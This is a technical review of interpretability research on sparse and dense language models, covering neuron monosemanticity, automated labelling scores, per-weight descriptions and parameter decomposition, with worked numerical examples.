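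*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical model whose true computation is known to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a direct connection. Common penalties on the number of active features can encourage this shortcut, because a direct connection may need fewer of these features than the full chain. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

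## Whether individual neurons and channels have a single meaning

A circuit diagram labels each node with a short description, such as "type of quote" for channel 460. Even if pruning has found the right nodes, that description may hold only for the task's prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 inside double-quoted strings and 0 inside single-quoted ones, so it has one meaning on the quote task. If its activation is also 4 inside comments, the description fails on ordinary code, and every edge leaving the neuron carries information about comments as well as quotes. If the neuron is active only inside double-quoted strings, but its activation is 2 in short strings and 6 in long ones, "inside a double-quoted string" explains when it is active but not how strongly.

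Saying that a node has a single meaning can involve three separate claims: that it has one meaning on a particular task, that it has one meaning across all training text, and that its magnitude has one meaning, as well as its on-off pattern. The task descriptions in the sparse code model require only the first claim. Finding circuits without task prompts requires the second, and calculating a node's effect on later nodes requires the third.

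### Nodes of the sparse code model on ordinary code

Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the string circuit on the whole pretraining distribution and found that only some have exactly one meaning there. Their published example is the attention head's write to channel 83, which favours one closing quote or the other. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They show text from the middle of the activation range as well as the extremes, which matters because unrelated meanings can appear at weaker activations. However, they chose this node as a good example and say that others are less clean.

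They also looked at randomly chosen live residual channels and displayed text from the top and bottom 5% of each channel's activations. They call these channels "somewhat interpretable" and note that models this small are unlikely to represent extremely complex concepts. This judgement is informal, with no score or dense model for comparison.

Circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several nodes, though much less than dense models do. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition within groups of a few nodes may be better for the model than giving each concept its own node, in which case some superposition will remain however the model is trained. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

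A node can also have a single meaning that is broader than its task suggests. Neuron 863, for example, detects double quotes in dictionaries and docstrings too.

### Forcing each node to take two values

The two-value test mentioned earlier turns every node in a circuit into a switch with a low value ℓ and a high value r. An activation below the midpoint of the two becomes ℓ, and any other becomes r. Gao and colleagues chose starting values for each node as follows:

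1. Find the node's smallest and largest activations.
2. Try cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them.
3. For each cutoff, set ℓ to the average of the activations below it and r to the average of those above it.
4. Keep the option that harms performance least.

They then introduced the switches gradually, using a number t that falls from 1 to 0 during training. At t = 1 the activations are unchanged, and at t = 0 the switches are fully applied. The schedule is t = (1 − progress)⁵, so t has fallen to 0.03 by the halfway point.

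In a simplified version of the node that represents list depth, the value is 0 outside lists, 0.1 in a flat list and 0.2 in a nested one, with each equally common. A cutoff of 0.05 gives ℓ = 0 and r = 0.15, so flat and nested lists look the same and the bracket task becomes impossible. A cutoff of 0.15 gives ℓ = 0.05 and r = 0.2, which keeps the distinction the task needs but makes a flat list look the same as code outside any list.

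Models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse on this test, as noted earlier, but wider models generally did better:

| Change to the model | Circuit size | Performance with two values per node |
|---|---|---|
| More total weights, same number nonzero | Smaller | Generally better |
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Smaller | Generally worse |

It is unclear why removing weights makes circuits smaller but harms performance on this test. A model with few connections may have to encode more information in the size of each activation, as the list-depth node does. Or the less sparse models may do better because their circuits have more nodes, whose rounding errors can partly cancel out.

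A node that fails the test can still be monosemantic, since list depth is a single quantity. But knowing only that such a node is "on" isn't enough to predict whether the next attention head will activate.

### Sparse activations can hide extra meanings

Activation sparsity is the more common way to encourage clear meanings. If only a few neurons can be active on each token, a concept that needs many neurons at once uses up much of that limit, just as a concept spread over many channels uses up many of the nonzero weights allowed in a weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues found that feature quality seems closely related to activation sparsity, and that weight sparsity lets a model have more active nodes before its features become polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity therefore partly substitute for each other.

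*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how activation sparsity can mislead. It introduced SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the layer. If four neurons have inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first has a share of 0.95 and an output of 3.79. If the inputs are (2, 2, 0, 0), the first two each have a share of 0.44 and an output of only 0.88. SoLU therefore favours giving a concept its own neuron.

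With SoLU, the proportion of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But SoLU only weakens patterns spread across several neurons, and the LayerNorm that follows rescales the outputs. A pattern such as (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) can therefore become strong again before it reaches the next weight matrix. A person who looks only at each neuron's strongest activations sees a neuron that seems to have a single meaning and misses its part in such patterns. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some concepts easier to find by hiding others.

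### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to use an exact limit. In their Sparse Transformer, published in October 2026, each MLP layer applies a ReLU, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a weak activation outside the top K has no effect on the output.

The model has five layers, 256 residual channels and eight attention heads per layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and K. Their main version has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight can be active on each token. The weights are dense, so each neuron still reads from and writes to all 256 channels.

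To measure whether the neurons have clear meanings, the researchers used an automated labelling score called AutoInterp on 100 randomly sampled neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most. Using only that description, it then had to say which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Ten of them did and ten did not. The score is the average accuracy:

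| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Using the descriptions, about 17 of 20 texts were sorted correctly for the Sparse Transformer and 12 of 20 for the dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 10. Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement, but the sparse model's margin over guessing is about 3.5 times the dense model's. The comparison with the wide dense model shows that extra width accounts for only a small part of the gain.

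The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, reading texts at several activation levels, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron in the first layer responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and "discuss", one in the middle layer to the moral at the end of a story, and one in the last layer to loud noises.

Small sets of these neurons can reproduce a prediction. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting all but 11 MLP neurons to zero preserves 95% of that probability, while zeroing only those 11 reduces it to a fifth. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%, with a median of 12. These circuits contain no attention channels, so they show which concepts the prediction depends on but not how the model moves them between tokens. The tests also used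 zero ablation on one prompt at a time, which is less demanding than the test Gao and colleagues used on their circuits.

### Compressing clear neurons into mixed ones

Because neurons in the Sparse Transformer have fairly clear meanings, Korznikov and colleagues could use them to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one layer of 8,192 sparse neurons. The dense layer matched them closely, with a normalised error of 7.8%.

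The researchers then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. By this measure, about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of the activity of a typical dense neuron. For example, the four main contributors to one dense neuron favour body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". In the other direction, each sparse neuron has 80% of its effect on about 20 dense neurons.

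Each dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it had absorbed. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. A dense weight can therefore be hard to interpret because it averages many connections that would each make sense alone.

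The figure of 150 is approximate because up to eight sparse neurons are active together, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them will also appear associated with the others. The researchers also forced the dense layer to copy computations that another model had divided among 8,192 neurons. A dense model trained directly on text might divide them differently. The stories also contain little abstract reasoning or world knowledge, and Korznikov and colleagues say a model this small could not represent much of either.

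### What a labelling score measures

Researchers can use automated scores to compare hundreds of neurons without relying on their own impressions, but a high score is weaker evidence of a single meaning than it seems.

One problem with the test in the Sparse Transformer study is that it is more likely to include texts with stronger activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 texts about loud noises and an activation of 1 on 400 texts about something unrelated. If the chance of selection is proportional to activation, the unrelated texts account for 400 of the 1,400 total units of activation, or 29%, so about three of the ten active test texts would be unrelated to noise. A description that mentions only loud noises would be correct for the other seven and for all ten inactive texts, giving a score of about 0.86. This is close to the Sparse Transformer's average, even though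 the description covers only a fifth of the texts that activate the neuron.

The limit of eight active neurons probably makes such cases less common, because it removes many weak activations. The dense models have no such limit, so the test may overstate how clear their neurons are. If so, the real difference between the models would be larger than the gap in their scores.

Test texts that don't activate the neuron can also make the task too easy. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to Python strings can predict that it will activate on a string rather than a paragraph of French, but not whether it will activate on a double-quoted string rather than a single-quoted one. A harder test would use texts that nearly match the description. Labelling scores can also be high for features from a network with random weights, so they need a suitable baseline. The score records only whether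 a text activates the neuron, not how strongly.

A low score can also mean either that a neuron has no single meaning or that it has one the labelling model failed to find. A series of 2026 studies on neurons in ordinary language models focuses on the second possibility.

### The case that ordinary neurons are already clean

In 2023 the usual view was that neurons in language models are a poor unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its human rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron of a small one-layer model. In an experiment the same year, GPT-4 explained few of GPT-2's neurons well.

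Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, now thinks such results mostly reflect weak tools and older models. In current models, a neuron multiplies a gate by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Each sign is called a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

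Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

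Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the count includes. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. This complication is manageable, but anyone reading the weights has to label both signs, because a weight of −3 from such a neuron suppresses the next neuron when the activation is positive and excites it when the activation is negative.

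His strongest evidence against superposition comes from image models. He changed the architecture of InceptionV1 in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

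This seems to conflict with the dense layer that absorbed about 150 sparse neurons for each of its own. The difference may come from training. Cammarata's small networks could learn coarser concepts, whereas the dense layer had to reproduce the output of 8,192 specific neurons. We don't yet know which of the two is a better model of what happens inside a large language model.

### Testing the claim on a large language model

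In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested several parts of this argument on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts on each token, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

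Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Grouping by circuit is a better test for circuit analysis than comparing the activating texts, because it shows whether the neuron's connections do the same job each time. They also found neurons that really are polysemantic.

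AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which a language model used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description, one token at a time. At high activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions thus predict when a neuron is active better than they predict how strongly it activates. The sparse code model showed the same weakness in the two-value test.

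*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, questions how far the sparsity result extends. The original test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8%. The reply also tested 23 open models, keeping just enough neurons per token in each to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

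Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, an explanation of a single token that includes them all would be far too long to read. A particular behaviour can involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features, and used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons directly. This removes one reason to train a second network to replace the neurons, but it does not show that each neuron in a circuit has a single meaning, because neurons in a small circuit can also do other things.

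Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons responded to few distinct tokens partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The reply does not include this check for the model Tigges and colleagues used, and inneratom-ai had not published the planned test of the 90% figure by the end of November 2026.

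testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general concern. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts a study uses. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary web pages may have another role on inputs that the study did not include. The sparse code model has the same limitation, since "all training text" there means Python code.

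### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things and still have one effect. Shone and Dunlap give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, does not mention the name.

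In circuit analysis, such a neuron needs separate labels for its inputs and outputs, because its incoming edges come from unrelated concepts while its outgoing edges all carry "John". Its labelling score would be low if based on the texts that activate it, even though its role in the model is easy to state.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely. Their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once therefore concerns outputs and depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages gradients over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy groups of positions.

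Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes weights easier to interpret, because the label for a neuron's output still applies when the output is used by a much later layer. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A concept can therefore be spread over many individually interpretable neurons, and scoring neurons one at a time would not show this.

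In a second study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. A label such as "harmful request" may therefore be right for a neuron that misses some cases.

### Residual channels in dense models

Most of this evidence concerns MLP neurons, and there is less reason to expect the residual channels of a dense model to have clear meanings. A neuron is a distinct unit because it applies a nonlinear function to its own input, whereas a residual channel has no such function. In principle, we could replace two channels x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, adjust the weights that read and write them, and get the same predictions. If the original channels had one meaning each, each new channel would have both.

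Training nevertheless seems to favour some channels over their mixtures. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared independently trained language models and found that individual channels in one model often respond to text much as individual channels in another do. This preference is close to zero before training and only partial afterwards. A channel that has a close match in another model may still have several meanings, because two models could learn the same mixture of meanings.

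The study suggests, but does not test, that a channel may take on the meaning of the few MLP neurons that supply most of its input. Few neurons can write to any one channel in a weight-sparse model, so if this explanation is right, its channels should have much clearer meanings. The sparse code model also limits how many channels a layer can read at once, which gives each channel something like its own nonlinear function. The two new channels in the example above would no longer be equivalent to the old ones, because a signal on x alone would take up two channels instead of one and need twice as many nonzero weights.

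## What individual weights do

Clear labels for two nodes are not enough to show what the weight between them contributes. Suppose a neuron reads a channel that is active on every double quote, but another input keeps the neuron switched off inside comments. The weight from the channel has no effect on double quotes in comments, even though the channel is active on them. In a study published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one nonzero weight at a time to find the inputs on which it changes the model's predictions. They didn't choose a behaviour in advance, so they could study weights that belong to no known circuit.

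In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) aimed to write a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) or a Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters. Such a description is easier to check than a verbal label because anyone can run it on new text.

### Finding where a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They processed each weight in five steps:

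1. They ran the model on a sample of text twice, once intact and once with the weight set to zero, and measured how much the prediction changed at each position.
2. They ranked the positions by the size of the change and kept the top ones, which together made up 90% of the total.
3. They gave these positions to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. It wrote 100 short Python functions, each a test meant to be true at positions like these and false elsewhere.
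4. For each test, they restored the weight only at the positions where the test was true and measured the loss. They then restored it only where the test was false and measured the loss again.
5. They scored each test from these losses and kept the best one as the weight's description.

The first step uses the KL divergence to measure how much removing a weight changes the model's output probabilities. If p is the probability that the intact model gives a token and q is the probability without the weight, the KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. For example, if removing the weight changes the probabilities of the only two possible tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities stay the same, it is 0.

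One weight in the code model connects channel 690 to neuron 1203 in the MLP of layer 6. Its best test is whether the current token is `import` or `from`. Removing the weight everywhere changes the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only on these two tokens undoes the whole change, and restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

### Recovery, inverse and score

To score a test, the researchers compare four values of the average loss. The numbers here are invented:

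| Where the weight is active | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere (the intact model) | 2.340 |
| Nowhere | 2.350 |
| Only where the test is true | 2.341 |
| Only where the test is false | 2.349 |

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is active only where the test is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss where true − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. Inverse is the same calculation for the positions where the test is false:

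inverse = 1 − (loss where false − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss)

This is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. A good test has a high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the worse of the two results:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

The score here is min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best test scores at least 0.75.

A test that is true at every position would have a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a perfect score, even though it gives no information about the weight. The researchers therefore reject any test that is true at more than half of all positions, or at none. This limit also keeps random tests below the threshold. A test that is true at a random 40% of positions should recover about 40% of the damage and score about 0.4, so no random test within the limit has an expected score above 0.5. The limit still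 allows vague descriptions, since a test can be true at 40% of positions and pass.

In the published examples, recovery and inverse usually add up to about 1. We would expect this if a weight mainly affects the prediction at the position where it acts, because each position's share of the damage then falls on one side of the test or the other. In such cases, the inverse provides little information beyond the recovery, and the coverage limit is the main protection against tests that are too broad.

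Scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that a single virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose a weight in the code model lowers the loss by 0.0010 at some positions and raises it by 0.0009 at others, for a net benefit of 0.0001. A test that finds only a fifth of the helpful positions restores a benefit of 0.0002. Its recovery is 2, so it passes easily despite missing most of what the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat recoveries above 1 as numerically unreliable and flag them in their diagrams.

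Recovery scores can also be negative. The string-closing weight scored −0.98 when its test was limited to the current token, meaning that restoring the weight at the chosen positions left almost twice as much damage as removing it everywhere.

### Results for four models

Of the four models, the code model is the weight-sparse one trained by Gao and colleagues, and about 99% of its weights are zero. The sparse and dense story models come from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, and about 98% of the weights in the sparse one are zero. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is a small dense language model trained on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

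A test could fit quirks of the text it was written from, especially when it is the best of 100 attempts. To check for this, the researchers divided each model's text into 12 slices. They used one slice to write and select the tests, a second for a single check on new text, and the other ten for a stricter check. To pass the strict check, a weight's average score over the ten slices had to be at least 0.75 and reliably above the level expected from an uninformative test. These are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed, with standard errors:

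| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 35.3 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 ± 1.4 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on a single slice of new text, and more than six times as high on the strict check. Comparing the code model with Pythia is less informative because they differ in training data and tokenizer as well as sparsity.

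The strict check widens the gap because scores in the dense models depend more on which text the researchers use. They estimated that lasting differences between weights account for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores within each sparse model, but 47% in Pythia.

The code model's rate also falls by more than half between the last two columns, from 35.3% to 15.0%. Part of this drop may come from the choice of weights, since the standard errors suggest that the first rate is based on about 150 weights and the second on about 440.

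The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of weights have a short description that identifies what they are used for. This range does not match any of the columns, and the paper does not explain it. An earlier version listed at ICML 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Those rates come from the single check on new text. The strict rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the better summary because they depend least on a lucky sample.

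Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. Because 98% or 99% of the weights are zero, this would be true even if no nonzero weight had an explanation.

### Large effects, small effects and the choice of labelling model

Removing a single weight usually changes the loss very little. The effects range from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, so the change of 0.010 in the worked example is unusually large. Below 0.000001, rounding errors can be as large as the effect, and a test can get a high score by chance.

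Weights with larger effects are more likely to have a description that works. But even among the sparse models' most important weights, those that change the loss by at least 0.0001, only about a quarter have a description that passes the strict check.

The dense story model has very few weights with effects this large, and the Pythia sample has none. This could explain some of the difference between sparse and dense models, since a dense model spreads its work over many more weights and each one leaves a weaker signal. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the sparse models also do better in the reported comparison of weights with similar effects.

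The pass rates also depend heavily on which language model writes the tests. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models generally found more descriptions. That gap is nearly as large as the code model's whole pass rate on new text, so a weight that fails may only need a better description.

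The order of the four models stayed the same with every labelling model and score threshold the researchers tried, and when they varied the number of candidate tests from 1 to 150. More candidates raised the pass rates, but in the sparse models the gains levelled off at around 100.

More elaborate tests do not explain why the sparse models did better. The median test is 186 characters long for the code model, 162 for the sparse story model, 164 for the dense story model and 229 for Pythia. Most of these tests check whether the current token is on a short list, and fewer also check a neighbouring token.

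The short English titles that accompany the tests can be misleading, and the score applies to the Python function, not the title. One Pythia weight is titled "technical and structured delimiters", but its test includes ordinary commas and full stops, and one example is a comma in an English sentence.

### A number detector with nine inputs

Neuron 1863 in the code model is active mainly on numbers, and a label based on its activations would probably mention only that. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the pipeline found a separate description for each. Different weights matter on one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, while others respond to numbers in general or to something else.

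A simplified version with three inputs shows how this can work. Suppose the first channel is 1 only on one-digit numbers, the second only on two-digit numbers and the third only on three-digit numbers, and each connects to the neuron with a weight of 2. The neuron's input is 2 on `7`, `42` and `200`, so its activation is the same for all three. Removing the weight from the second channel switches the neuron off on `42` but doesn't change its activation on `7` or `200`. The neuron therefore combines three narrower detectors, and someone who recorded only its activation could not tell them apart.

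The method gives more mixed results for the two neurons in the string-closing circuit. The circuit uses one input weight to each neuron. The weight from channel 207 to the double-quote neuron scores 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to the single-quote neuron scores 0.98, so the method can describe their roles on ordinary code as well as on the quote-task prompts. But another input weight to the double-quote neuron scores 0.00, and one to the single-quote neuron, which seems to concern quoted items in lists, scores only 0.34. A neuron with a clear meaning can therefore have input weights that the method fails to describe.

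The sparse story model has a neuron that is strongly active on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects on individual predictions and grouped them by their tests:

| Role | Number of weights | Examples of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the neuron's input on verbs of speech | 6 | "said", "roared", "shouted" |
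| Lower it on verbs of thought | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Lower it on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops |
| Respond to particular words or phrases | 3 | "as", "called out" |

The negative weights help explain how the neuron distinguishes "said" from "thought", two words that appear in similar sentences. A list of the texts that activate the neuron most would include "said" but would not show that three negative weights keep the neuron from activating on "thought".

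The evidence for some of the groups is weaker. The modal-verb weight has a recovery of 0.27, well below the threshold, and the researchers assigned its role partly by comparing it with the neuron's other weights. The remaining 66 weights had effects too small to analyse.

The neuron's lowest activations are on "is" and "are". The researchers attribute much of this to the punctuation weights, because these words often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. This explanation is less convincing, because an MLP weight acts on the current token's residual vector, so a weight that matters at a comma does not by itself lower the neuron's activation on a later "is". An attention layer would first have to carry the signal forward, and then we would expect the weight to matter at "is" too.

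### What the tests cannot express

The method finds when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The test for `import` and `from` does not show whether the weight makes module names more likely or other tokens less likely. A positive and a negative weight could have the same test. To learn what the weight does, a researcher still has to look at its sign, the meaning of channel 690, and where neuron 1203 writes its output.

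The test result may also mostly reflect when the channel is active, rather than what the weight does. A weight has no effect where the channel it reads is zero, so if channel 690 is active only on these two keywords, any weight that reads it can matter only there. A useful comparison would be a simpler rule that predicts an effect wherever the channel is strongly active. If that rule did as well, the weight's description would add little to the channel's. Separate tests would be most useful for weights like the one in the opening example, which matter on only some of the inputs that activate their channel.

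The tests are also limited to what a short function can find in nearby tokens. They cannot easily check whether a phrase refers to a person, or whether a bracket opened 50 tokens earlier is still open. Looking back a few tokens was enough for the string-closing weight, but a weight that depends on something further back would probably fail even if its role were simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the approach could find. They suggest letting the tests use a parser, which tracks the code's structure, or the outputs of trained classifiers.

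The rates cover only MLP weights. The paper gives one example of an interpretable attention weight but does not estimate how common such weights are. Attention performs much of the computation in all three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand.

Another problem with the code model is that its test data came from a different source than its training data. OpenAI has not released the synthetic Python used for training, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss was 2.34 on CodeParrot, compared with 3.70 on English children's stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. This shows that CodeParrot is much closer to the training data than English or French prose is, but almost any Python code would be, so the comparison doesn't establish how closely CodeParrot matches the training data.

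Lin and colleagues encountered this difference when they built a public viewer for the same model. Existing Python datasets usually contain comments, variable names and strings with words the model never saw in training, and the texts that most activated its neurons were impossible to interpret. The results were clearer after they removed or replaced the unfamiliar words. A similar mismatch could have made some weights in the code model look less interpretable than they are, or hidden roles that appear only in the original data. The story models do not have this problem because the researchers tested them on their training text.

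## Bracket closing in a dense model whose weights are split into parts

In the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, almost no single weight had a description that held up on new text. Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix of a dense model as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, without changing the model. Each subcomponent has rank one, which means that it reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. Its output for an input x is (v·x)u.

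For example, take a layer whose inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), with a weight matrix that has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). All four weights are nonzero and contribute to the output on every input. But the matrix is also the sum of two subcomponents:

| Subcomponent | Reads | Writes | Output for (2, 2) | Output for (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
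| B | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Sum | | | (4, 0) | (0, 6) |

Each input needs only one of the two. We could also split the matrix by column, with one subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 1), and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, −1). These add up to the same matrix, but every input needs both. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like A and B, in which each input needs few subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts in superposition.

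### From attributions to random removal

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed that a model's components should add up to the original weights, that each input should need as few of them as possible, and that each component should be simple. They argue that even if a model spreads the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers, a single vector with one entry for every weight in the model can represent this fact. Subtracting that vector from the weights should change the output only on inputs where the model uses the fact.

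Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the k components with the largest estimates and trains them to reproduce the model's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each component took up as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only when k and other settings were within a narrow range, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

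Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by using rank-one subcomponents and learning how important each one is on each input. The importance g runs from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. With an importance of 0.4, its strength can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and with an importance of 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1. Training rewards masked models that give the same output as the original and penalises high importances. A subcomponent can therefore have a low importance only if weakening it does little harm. This method recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy models and of two harder ones.

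Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to transformers, where a token's importance depends on its context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager", even if both tokens have the same value vector. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer to the function that estimates importance.

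The first model to be decomposed had two layers and was trained to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token after it. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model gave nearly the same answers as the original, but the attention in its first layer was noticeably different. The training was based only on the final prediction, so this difference may be at positions that do not affect the answer.

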